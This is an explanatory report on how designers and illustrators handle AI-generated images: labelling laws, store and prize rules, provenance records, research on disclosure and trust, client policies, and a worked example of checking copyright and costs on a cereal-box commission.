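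Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China further regulates AI-generated content* (2025) adds that nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or conceal the labels. A designer who crops out the "AI-generated" notice before sending a picture to a Chinese client could break this rule. HexCode's *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (2026) reports that the regulator included a labelling case among the enforcement examples it published in September 2026. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that a wider campaign had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content, though it mainly targeted false information, impersonation, violent or vulgar material and harm to children.

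The United States has no general federal law requiring labels on AI-generated images. New York passed a law in December 2025 that requires advertisements, from June 2026, to disclose "synthetic performers", meaning generated people who look like real performers but aren't recognisable as anyone in particular. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. An agency needs a notice for a generated fashion model in a New York campaign, but not for a generated beach behind a real model. California's AI Transparency Act applies to companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users, not to designers. These companies must embed hidden marks, offer users an optional visible label and provide a free detection tool. A 2025 amendment moved the Act's start date to 2 August 2026.

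### Stores, prizes and conventions

Private rules affect more everyday design work than these laws do. The table lists some of the best-known ones, with the dates when organisations introduced or revised them.

| Organisation | Rule on generated images | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, the largest PC game store | Developers must disclose generated content that players see in the game or its marketing | January 2024, revised January 2026 |
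| itch.io, a store for independent games | Sellers of game art and other assets must state whether AI generated them | November 2024 |
| Adobe Stock | Accepts them if the contributor labels them | December 2022 |
| Getty Images | Does not accept them from contributors | September 2022 |
| Amazon's self-publishing service | Authors must tell Amazon about generated covers and illustrations, but Amazon doesn't tell buyers | September 2023 |
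| San Diego Comic-Con art show | Excludes art made wholly or partly with AI | January 2026 |

Comic-Con used to let artists display AI work if they labelled it and didn't sell it, but it changed the rule within days of artists' complaints. Disclosure has become common on Steam, where the game consultancy Totally Human Media counted about 7,800 games with an AI disclosure in July 2025. That was 7% of the store's catalogue, and the share was about a fifth among games released that year.

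A label on a stock image can also get lost before publication. In 2023 readers noticed that the British paperback of Sarah J. Maas's novel *House of Earth and Blood* had an AI-generated wolf on its cover. The image came from Adobe Stock, where the contributor had labelled it as generated, but the publisher, Bloomsbury, said it hadn't known the image was made with AI.

### Disputed cases

In December 2025 the Indie Game Awards withdrew two prizes, including Game of the Year, from *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*. Its French developer, Sandfall Interactive, had declared that it used no generative AI, but it had used some AI-generated textures as placeholders, left a few in the released game by mistake, and replaced them within days. The game had already sold millions of copies and won the top prize at the larger Game Awards, so the practical loss was small, but a little-known studio might not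 recover as easily.

Creators can also be penalised for someone else's use of AI. In November 2025, New Zealand's main book awards disqualified works of fiction by Stephanie Johnson and Elizabeth Smither because their covers contained AI-generated material. The writers hadn't made the covers, and the publisher said the designs were finished before the awards announced the rule. The rule protects illustrators, but in this case it denied two writers the chance to win a NZ$65,000 prize.

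Artists are also falsely accused of using AI. In December 2022 moderators of r/Art, a Reddit forum with more than 20 million members, banned the Vietnamese digital artist Ben Moran over a painting they believed was made with AI. Moran had painted it as a commissioned book cover and offered to show the working files. A moderator replied that even if Moran had painted it, the design looked so much like AI that it didn't matter, and suggested finding another style. Artists are especially exposed to such accusations when AI generators imitate their style well, because viewers come to associate that style with AI.

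Experts also misjudge whether an image was made with AI. In June 2024 Miles Astray entered a real photograph of a flamingo in the AI category of the 1839 Awards, a photography competition. The jury gave it third place, and the organisers disqualified it when he revealed that it was real.

### How an image records its history

Content Credentials are one attempt to replace guesswork with a record. They follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and other companies founded in 2021. Suppose a designer generates a picture of a marsh and edits it in Photoshop, and both tools support the standard:

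1. The generator writes a record that identifies the tool and indicates that AI made the picture.
2. It calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file, and adds it to the record.
3. It signs the record with a secret digital key. Anyone can check the signature against a public certificate.
4. When the designer exports her edited version, Photoshop writes and signs a new record, which lists her edits and includes the generator's record as a source.

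A valid signature shows which software wrote the record and that nobody has changed the file since, but not that a photograph matches its caption or that a picture infringes no copyright.

The record is easy to lose because it is stored alongside the picture, not in the pixels. Screenshots don't include it, and some editing programs and many websites remove it. A missing record therefore doesn't show whether a picture was made with AI. The EU code also requires an invisible watermark in the pixels that should survive ordinary changes such as cropping and compression. Signatories must also try to preserve existing records when users upload a picture for editing. At present, someone with a file without a record may have to try each company's detector in turn. The code requires a common way of finding the right detector by 2 February 2027, according to *European AI Office releases Code of Practice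 on Transparency of AI-generated content* from CEPIC, the association of picture agencies.

Metadata records can also lead to misleading labels. In 2024 Meta began labelling pictures on Instagram and Facebook "Made with AI", partly based on their metadata. Photographers complained that the label appeared on real photographs after minor retouching in Photoshop, and in July Meta changed it to "AI info".

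### What a label does to the same picture

Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues tested the effect of labels in *Humans versus AI* (2023) by showing 149 participants 30 AI-generated pictures, randomly labelled as human-made or AI-made. Participants rated the pictures labelled human-made higher for liking, beauty, profundity and worth. Kobe Millet and colleagues found a similar bias in four experiments with 1,708 people, and it was stronger among those who thought of creativity as uniquely human.

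Labelling a picture as AI-made seems to lower ratings of its appearance only modestly. Alwin de Rooij's 2025 meta-analysis of many experiments found generally small effects, but small differences in ratings can matter when a client is choosing between two similar portfolios. C. Blaine Horton Jr. and colleagues (2023) found that people devalued pictures labelled as AI-made even when they thought a human had collaborated on them, so disclosing that AI did only part of the work may not prevent this. Seeing AI-labelled work also made people rate human work as more creative, which gives artists who don't use AI a reason to advertise that.

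Disclosing AI use can reduce trust in the designer. In *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported 13 experiments in which people trusted those who disclosed AI use less than those who didn't mention it. In the experiment on graphic designers, disclosure lowered clients' trust by about 20%. Trust fell even further when somebody else exposed the AI use.

Designers therefore have a short-term reason to stay silent and a long-term reason not to. Suppose disclosure costs a designer 20% of a client's trust and exposure costs 50%. Considering only trust, silence is better if the chance of exposure is below 40%. For a single job it probably is. But if each job carries a 5% chance of exposure, the chance of at least one exposure over ten jobs is

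1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

The 50% and the 5% are only illustrations. One exposure can damage a designer's reputation with every client, and can also mean a lost prize, a breach of contract or a fine. A client who pays for hand-drawn work is also entitled to know if it isn't hand-drawn, however unlikely they are to find out.

### How much AI use is enough?

Some people want any use of AI disclosed. Their best argument is that many objections to generators concern how the work was made. If a game studio replaces its concept artist with a generator and then has someone repaint the results, players see nothing generated, but the concept artist has still lost the job. A strict rule also spares organisers from arguing over what percentage of a work was generated.

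The main difficulty is that ordinary software now contains AI. Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, whose store competes with Steam, argued in November 2025 that AI labels made no sense for game stores because nearly all future games would involve AI. A label that every game carries does not help buyers tell games apart. A very strict rule can also discourage honesty by leaving a studio that admits to one AI-generated placeholder texture worse off than a studio that hides many.

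Most institutions have settled on a narrower test, though the details differ. Steam's revised form covers content that players encounter, not tools that make developers more efficient. Amazon requires authors to disclose AI-generated material, even after heavy editing, but not their own work that AI helped to refine. The EU guidelines don't require machine-readable marking for removing dust spots or making minor colour corrections, but they do for adding or removing a person if that changes the picture's meaning.

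A specific statement, such as "background generated, figure drawn by hand", is more useful than a yes-or-no label, partly because it lets viewers apply their own standard. The EU offers separate icons for generated and modified content, and in its user tests people understood icons better when they came with explanatory text.

The rules differ widely for the novel cover with a generated marsh and a hand-drawn girl. In the EU, it probably needs no visible label, because few readers expect a novel's cover to show a real place. In China, it needs a visible label. If the novelist publishes the book herself through Amazon, she has to tell the company that the marsh is AI-generated. Under New Zealand's 2025 prize rules, the marsh could have disqualified the novel.

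## How do these risks change a commission, from brief to delivery?

Designers who use image generators mostly use them for ideas at the start of a job and for retouching at the end. Clients often accept generated roughs but restrict what goes into the finished work. A designer who wants to own the copyright in the picture and avoid copying other people's work has to check the generated image and redraw much of it, which can use up most of the time the generator saved.

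### Where practitioners use generators

Estimates of how common AI is in creative work vary widely. Creative Boom's *The state of the creative industry 2026* (2026) reports that 86% of 882 creative professionals used AI tools, although only 10% thought AI's overall effect on their industry was positive. Jiang and colleagues found that 88% of the professional visual artists they surveyed never used image generators. Creative Boom asked about AI tools in general, so its figure probably includes designers who only use a chatbot to draft emails. The survey by Jiang and colleagues may have attracted critics of AI.

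People who refuse to use generators still have to deal with generated pictures. In the same survey, 45% came across them daily in their work. One 3D artist had to start from images that clients had generated, and a graphic designer had stopped updating Photoshop and kept turning off its new features.

Creatives who do use AI keep it to certain stages. Adobe surveyed 1,433 creatives in the US and UK in April 2026 for *The Future of Creative Work* (2026). Among American professionals, 84.8% felt positive about AI's effect on brainstorming. Among American photographers, 57.6% made substantial use of generative AI to remove distracting backgrounds, but only 24.1% of American professionals used it in reviews with collaborators. Adobe sells these tools, but surveys by others show a similar pattern. For *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) asked 50 independent creatives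 in November 2025 how much of their process AI supported. A quarter or less was the answer from 27 of them, and only six put it above half.

Game companies are more cautious about what players see. The Game Developers Conference's *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026) covers more than 2,300 people who work in games. Of the 36% who used generative AI in their jobs, 81% used it for research or brainstorming, 19% for generating assets such as artwork, and 5% for features that players encounter.

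Copyright is one reason professionals hold back from using AI. In Adobe's survey, 56.7% of British professionals worried about infringing copyright or trade marks when they used AI outputs. Even among a group of enthusiastic users in another Adobe study, 68% were concerned about copyright. The worry also seems to persist with experience. *Where Does the Human End?* followed Chinese digital painters for five years, and copyright remained one of the limits they set on their use of AI, although the systems improved.

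Nobody seems to have measured how many hours designers spend checking generated images. The closest evidence comes from *Generative AI in Game Development* (2025), which combines ten interview-based and similar studies of game developers. It describes work moving from making assets to checking them, and developers leaving assets out of games because they didn't know where the material came from.

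### What clients and employers allow

Netflix has published one of the most detailed policies. It released the guidance for production partners in August 2025, and Kidscreen's *Netflix publishes a policy for GenAI in content production* (2025) explains that partners must disclose every use of generative AI, but need legal approval for only some. According to TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production*, telling their Netflix contact may be enough if all of these are true:

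1. the outputs don't substantially recreate copyrighted or unowned material;
2. the tools don't store, reuse or train on production data;
3. the partner works in a secure enterprise account where possible;
4. the generated material is temporary and won't be in the finished production;
5. AI doesn't replace performances or union-covered work without consent.

If a partner can't confirm one of these, it has to ask Netflix, which may require written approval. Partners always need approval to generate main characters and other central visual elements. Netflix's example is a second killer doll for *Squid Game*.

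Netflix's rules for its partners go further than copyright law. They tell partners not to prompt for an image "inspired by McCurry's Afghan Girl" without permission, although a picture inspired by Steve McCurry's photograph could be lawful. They also bar partners from training a model on another artist's past work unless they have cleared the rights. But they don't ban generated material from finished work, and Netflix had already used some in its series *The Eternaut*, according to Kidscreen.

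Some game companies are stricter. Pocketpair, the studio behind *Palworld*, said its new publishing arm would not handle games that use generative AI, according to a PC Gamer article cited in *Dream machine* (2026), a study of AI and the creative economy. Wizards of the Coast, which publishes *Magic: The Gathering*, doesn't allow artists to use generators for finished cards. In January 2024 it insisted that people had made a marketing image for the game, then admitted that some elements from an outside supplier were AI-generated. It blamed the AI features now built into standard software such as Photoshop. A ban on generated material is therefore hard to follow unless it explicitly covers such features.

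GDC found that 78% of respondents worked for companies with some kind of AI policy, most commonly one that made AI use optional. Advertising and design seem to be behind. The *AI & Creativity Report 2026*, from the British design and advertising charity D&AD, found that most brands and agencies have no written policy. Illustrators get conflicting instructions as a result. One told Jiang and colleagues that publishing clients strongly enforced bans on AI while advertising clients were more relaxed.

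Few contracts between agencies and brands are public. The World Federation of Advertisers' (WFA) *Eighty percent of brands have concerns about agency use of GenAI* (2024) reports that, in September 2024, more than half of the companies surveyed planned to review their agency contracts because of AI. The survey was small, with 54 responses from 48 companies, according to Research Live's *Brand owners have ‘concerns’ over generative AI, says WFA*. Only 40% of the brands that used generative AI put it in campaigns that consumers would see, according to Adgully's *Brands hesitant on GenAI adoption due to copyright & IP risks*. Many may be less cautious now, but some companies still restrict AI in finished work. An art director told Adobe in 2026 that her team could use AI for storyboards and mock-ups but could not generate people for finished advertisements. Another art director's company allowed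 AI in final work only if the model was trained ethically and without infringing copyright.

The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, offers a model clause that requires a publisher to get the author's approval before using AI-generated art on a book cover. The clause still lets human designers use AI as a tool if they control the result.

Union agreements mostly regulate how employers introduce AI. The Animation Guild's 2024 contract with the big American studios lets employers require artists to use generative AI, but employers must notify the artists, who can ask for a consultation. Some members campaigned against the deal because they thought its AI protections were too weak. Under the 2024 agreement for film crews, which covers many art department staff, employers can't make someone write prompts in a way that displaces another covered worker. Freelance illustrators usually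 have no such agreement. In the survey by Jiang and colleagues, only 12% belonged to a union or similar body.

The lawsuit against Midjourney has revealed little about how film studios use generators, because the studios had to disclose only "consumer-facing" uses of AI, according to Hiru News' *Midjourney demands studios reveal AI use in legal battle* (2026). Concept art and storyboards would normally fall outside that limit. Midjourney's claim that subscribers used studio email addresses suggests that some studio employees had accounts, but it doesn't show that generated pictures reached a film.

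### The brief

A British muesli company asks a freelance illustrator in Leeds for a picture of a hare running through a barley field. It will print the picture on its boxes, which it sells in the UK and the United States, and it hopes to put the hare on mugs later.

She quotes £1,750 for five days' work, or £350 a day. That is the median day rate in Creative Boom's *Illustrator pricing in 2026* (2026), although only 90 UK illustrators gave a usable figure. Like half of the illustrators who explained their pricing, she charges by the project rather than for her time.

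The main risk at this stage is an unclear agreement. *Brief2Design* (2026) reports interviews with six graphic designers, with 10 to 28 years' experience, who consistently began by analysing the client's requirements. These were often abstract or short of detail. A vague brief matters more when the designer uses a generator, because the model fills the gaps with whatever its training makes likely.

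The illustrator therefore asks whether the company bans AI at any stage, where it will sell the boxes and whether it needs to own the picture. She also asks where the images on the company's mood board came from. One is a photograph of a hare that somebody saved from a website. Looking at it for ideas is fine, but uploading it to a generator would copy it without permission.

A careful contract would include these terms:

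- **AI use.** She may use generators for research and rough sketches, and the company must agree in writing to any generated material in the final artwork.
- **Ownership.** She assigns her copyright in the parts she made, and both sides accept that generated parts may have none.
- **Warranty.** She promises that she hasn't knowingly copied anyone's work, and her liability is limited to her fee.
- **References.** The company is responsible for any pictures it asks her to use.

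The ownership and warranty terms have a firm basis in law. An unqualified promise that the work is original and infringes nothing could make her liable for a copy she couldn't have recognised. A qualified promise leaves the company with that risk, and a photographer could still sue either of them. If a large client refuses to limit her liability and insists on its standard contract, her safest option is to keep generated material out of the final artwork.

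Agreeing these terms might take an extra hour, or more if she pays a solicitor, but a dispute would cost far more. If the company had to throw away 20,000 boxes that cost 30p each, it would lose £6,000, more than three times her fee.

### Exploration

The illustrator now wants ideas for the hare's pose, the light and the viewpoint. An unpublished rough is less risky than a printed box, because a copyright owner is unlikely to find out about a private sketch. But making an unauthorised copy can infringe even if nobody publishes it, so the lawyer Randall McCarthy was too reassuring when he told Bloomberg Government that nobody is guilty of infringement "before you're done painting".

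The greater danger is that a copied idea survives into the final picture. She can reduce this risk by leaving the names of artists and characters out of her prompts. In Sony's tests, naming a character made generators much more likely to reproduce it, and leaving names out avoids creating evidence of deliberate imitation. She should also ask for a hare in a field, not a "muesli box mock-up", because generators have reproduced shops' template photographs when prompts included product phrases.

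A prompt can still be risky. A running hare with a waistcoat and a pocket watch would resemble the March Hare and the White Rabbit from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, whose original illustrations are out of copyright, but also Disney's versions, which are still in copyright. She should leave out these details unless the brief needs them.

Designers don't seem to choose tools mainly for legal safety. In the survey by Hopkins and colleagues, 26 of the 50 respondents mentioned Midjourney, which offers no indemnity, while at most three mentioned Adobe Firefly. The researchers also had professionals compare four image models on brand design tasks. GPT Image 1.5 won the most comparisons at the idea stage (63%), while Gemini 3 Pro Image won the most at the mock-up (63%) and refinement (66%) stages. A designer who chose only on quality might therefore use two companies' tools on one picture,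 each with its own terms on ownership, privacy and indemnity.

Using AI tools can also expose confidential work. The muesli company may not want competitors to see its new design, and Midjourney makes pictures public by default. Netflix requires confidential material to be kept out of consumer tools. An illustrator who has signed a confidentiality agreement has a legal duty to do this, and without one it is still a sensible precaution.

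A designer can use a generator without using any of its pictures. A creative director told Adobe that his team brainstorms first, then gives the brief to an AI system, and starts again if the AI produces any of the same ideas. This checks whether an idea is obvious and takes only a few minutes, but it doesn't check whether a picture infringes copyright.

### Drafting

She picks a draft that shows the hare from low in the barley, leaping to the left. Before working on it further, she needs to know whether it copies an existing picture.

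She first generates the scene again with different starting noise. If the same hare or crooked fence keeps appearing, the model may have memorised it. She then runs the picture through two reverse image search services. TinEye looks for copies and edited versions of the same image, while Google's search also finds pictures that look similar. She searches the whole draft, then the hare on its own, then a mirror image. Since this hare may become a brand, she also looks for similar hares in the British and American trade mark registers.

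Automated similarity scores are less useful to her. *AMCR* (2025) presents a tool that compares a generated image with a copyrighted one, but somebody has to supply the copyrighted image. That works for a photographer who has spotted a suspicious box, but an illustrator doesn't know what she might have copied. *CopyJudge* (2025) reports that common similarity measures don't always agree with human judgements of infringement. Scores can also raise false alarms. In *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, some measures flagged pictures of entirely different subjects because they shared a style, such as the warm colours of Renaissance painting.

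So she has to judge the search results herself. Dozens of photographs of leaping hares would not be evidence of copying, because hares leap in much the same way. But if a photograph had the same leg positions, viewpoint, bent barley stalks and light as the draft, that would be a good reason to discard the draft. Changing the colours or flipping the picture would not be enough, because the copied composition would remain.

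A search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that the draft is safe. A search engine can't find pictures it hasn't indexed, such as a print in an old wildlife book or a drawing on a site that blocks it. No law requires a search, and infringement doesn't depend on whether she searched. Searching still reduces the chance of printing a copy, and it may help to show that any copying was innocent, which can affect damages in the UK and the United States.

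A search can also count against her. If she finds a close match, saves the page and uses the draft anyway, a court could treat the saved page as proof that she knew about the match. She should search only if she is prepared to act on what she finds.

### Finishing

The muesli company needs copyright in the hare to stop other firms from using it. Copyright requires human authorship in the United States, and the British rule on computer-generated works is too uncertain to rely on for a brand.

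The illustrator therefore draws the hare herself, from her own sketches and several photographs, and paints over much of the barley. The more of the visible picture she determines, the more copyright the company gets. This precaution has the strongest legal basis but takes the longest.

An artist who redraws a generated draft owns what she adds, but redrawing doesn't undo any copying in the draft. If the draft reproduced a photograph and she traces it by hand, she has copied the photograph too, much as Kat Von D did in her tattoo of Miles Davis. The draft therefore has to be cleared before she redraws it.

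Copyright and indemnity can also conflict. A provider's indemnity may exclude pictures that the customer has changed, so a studio that repaints an image may own much more of it but lose the indemnity. If the studio leaves the image alone, it may keep the indemnity but have no copyright. Ownership matters more for a hare that will become a brand, but a company may reasonably prefer the indemnity for a web banner that runs for two weeks.

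Retouching also needs care. If she removes a stray stalk with an AI tool, she changes almost nothing of legal importance, but she still breaks a contract that bans all use of AI. If she uses the same program to extend the field across the back of the box, she adds generated material that the company may not own and that she has to report under the contract.

### Delivery

At delivery, most of the work is record-keeping. The illustrator gives the company the artwork and a short statement of how it was made, such as "hare drawn by hand, barley field generated and partly repainted". The company needs the statement if it registers the picture in the United States, where it must exclude the generated parts from its copyright claim.

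She keeps her own copy of these items:

- the brief, contract and any emails about AI;
- her sketches and reference photographs, with their licences;
- the prompts, unedited outputs, tool names and version numbers;
- the search results, with dates;
- the layered artwork file.

Sketches and layers are legally useful because they help to prove what the artist made, as Kent Keirsey's time-lapse recording did. Artists also use records to defend themselves against false accusations. One told Jiang and colleagues that they now record the making of most of their pieces to prove that they didn't use AI. An illustrator told the researchers that being caught using it was "a death sentence" in any serious field.

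Saved prompts could count against her if they name another illustrator, but deleting them after a complaint arrives would be worse, because courts can penalise people who destroy evidence. Under British law, a copyright owner usually has six years to sue over each infringement, so it is prudent to keep the file until six years after the company stops selling the boxes.

### What the precautions cost

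No study gives reliable timings for such a job, so the hours in this table are invented to show how the costs add up. Her fee works out at £50 an hour, based on seven-hour days.

| Stage | All by hand | Generated, no precautions | Checked, whole picture redrawn | Checked, only the hare drawn by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Exploration | 8 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Drafting | 8 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
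| Finishing | 14 | 4 | 13 | 7 |
| Delivery | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| **Total hours** | **35** | **12** | **29** | **23** |

The generator saves her 23 hours if she takes no precautions, but only six if she checks everything and redraws the whole picture. Redrawing takes nine of the 17 hours that the precautions add, and the contract, searches and records take the other eight. At her rate, the six hours saved are worth £300.

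Drawing only the hare by hand is a sensible compromise. It saves 12 hours, worth £600, and gives the company copyright in the part it wants to build a brand on. A competitor could copy the generated field, but that matters less.

She may have to charge less for that version, though. One illustrator said in Creative Boom's pricing survey that selling full copyright "basically triples" the fee, which would be £5,250 here. A company that pays that much can reasonably expect to own the whole picture.

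Clients may also respond to AI's speed by cutting pay or shortening deadlines. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025) cites research in which clients used AI's efficiency to push down pay, particularly for freelancers and people early in their careers. A third of the artists surveyed by Jiang and colleagues reported shorter deadlines, and people who pitch for commercial work told Adobe that their deadlines had shrunk from weeks to days. If the muesli company expects a finished hare in two days because AI is fast, the illustrator has 14 hours, which isn't enough for any of the careful versions in the table.

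### A freelancer and a large studio

A large design studio doing the same job can buy an enterprise account with an indemnity, have a lawyer write one standard clause for hundreds of jobs, and pay a search firm to clear an important character. The illustrator in Leeds has to do or buy all of this for one £1,750 commission. In Creative Boom's survey of the industry, nearly 47% of self-employed creatives earned less than £30,000 a year, so many of them would struggle to pay even a modest legal bill.

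The studio is more exposed than the illustrator because it publishes more pictures and involves more people. If, purely for illustration, one published image in 2,000 closely resembled a protected work, a studio that published 1,000 generated images a year would have about a 39% chance of publishing at least one such image, while an illustrator who published ten would have about a 0.5% chance. The illustrator also knows how she made each of her images, while the studio depends on what its employees, freelancers and suppliers tell it. Some of them have reasons to keep quiet. A game designer told GDC that they don't tell anyone how they use AI "for fear of backlash".

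Employees have less choice than freelancers about using the tools. Jiang and colleagues found that artists whose superiors encouraged AI tended to have formal jobs, while those whose clients discouraged it were mostly freelancers or dealt with clients directly. One comics artist said that not using generative AI was part of the reason many clients came to them. Drawing the whole box by hand would take the illustrator in Leeds six hours longer than the fully checked and redrawn version. But she wouldn't need an AI clause or have any generated material to clear, and she could advertise the work as hand-drawn.
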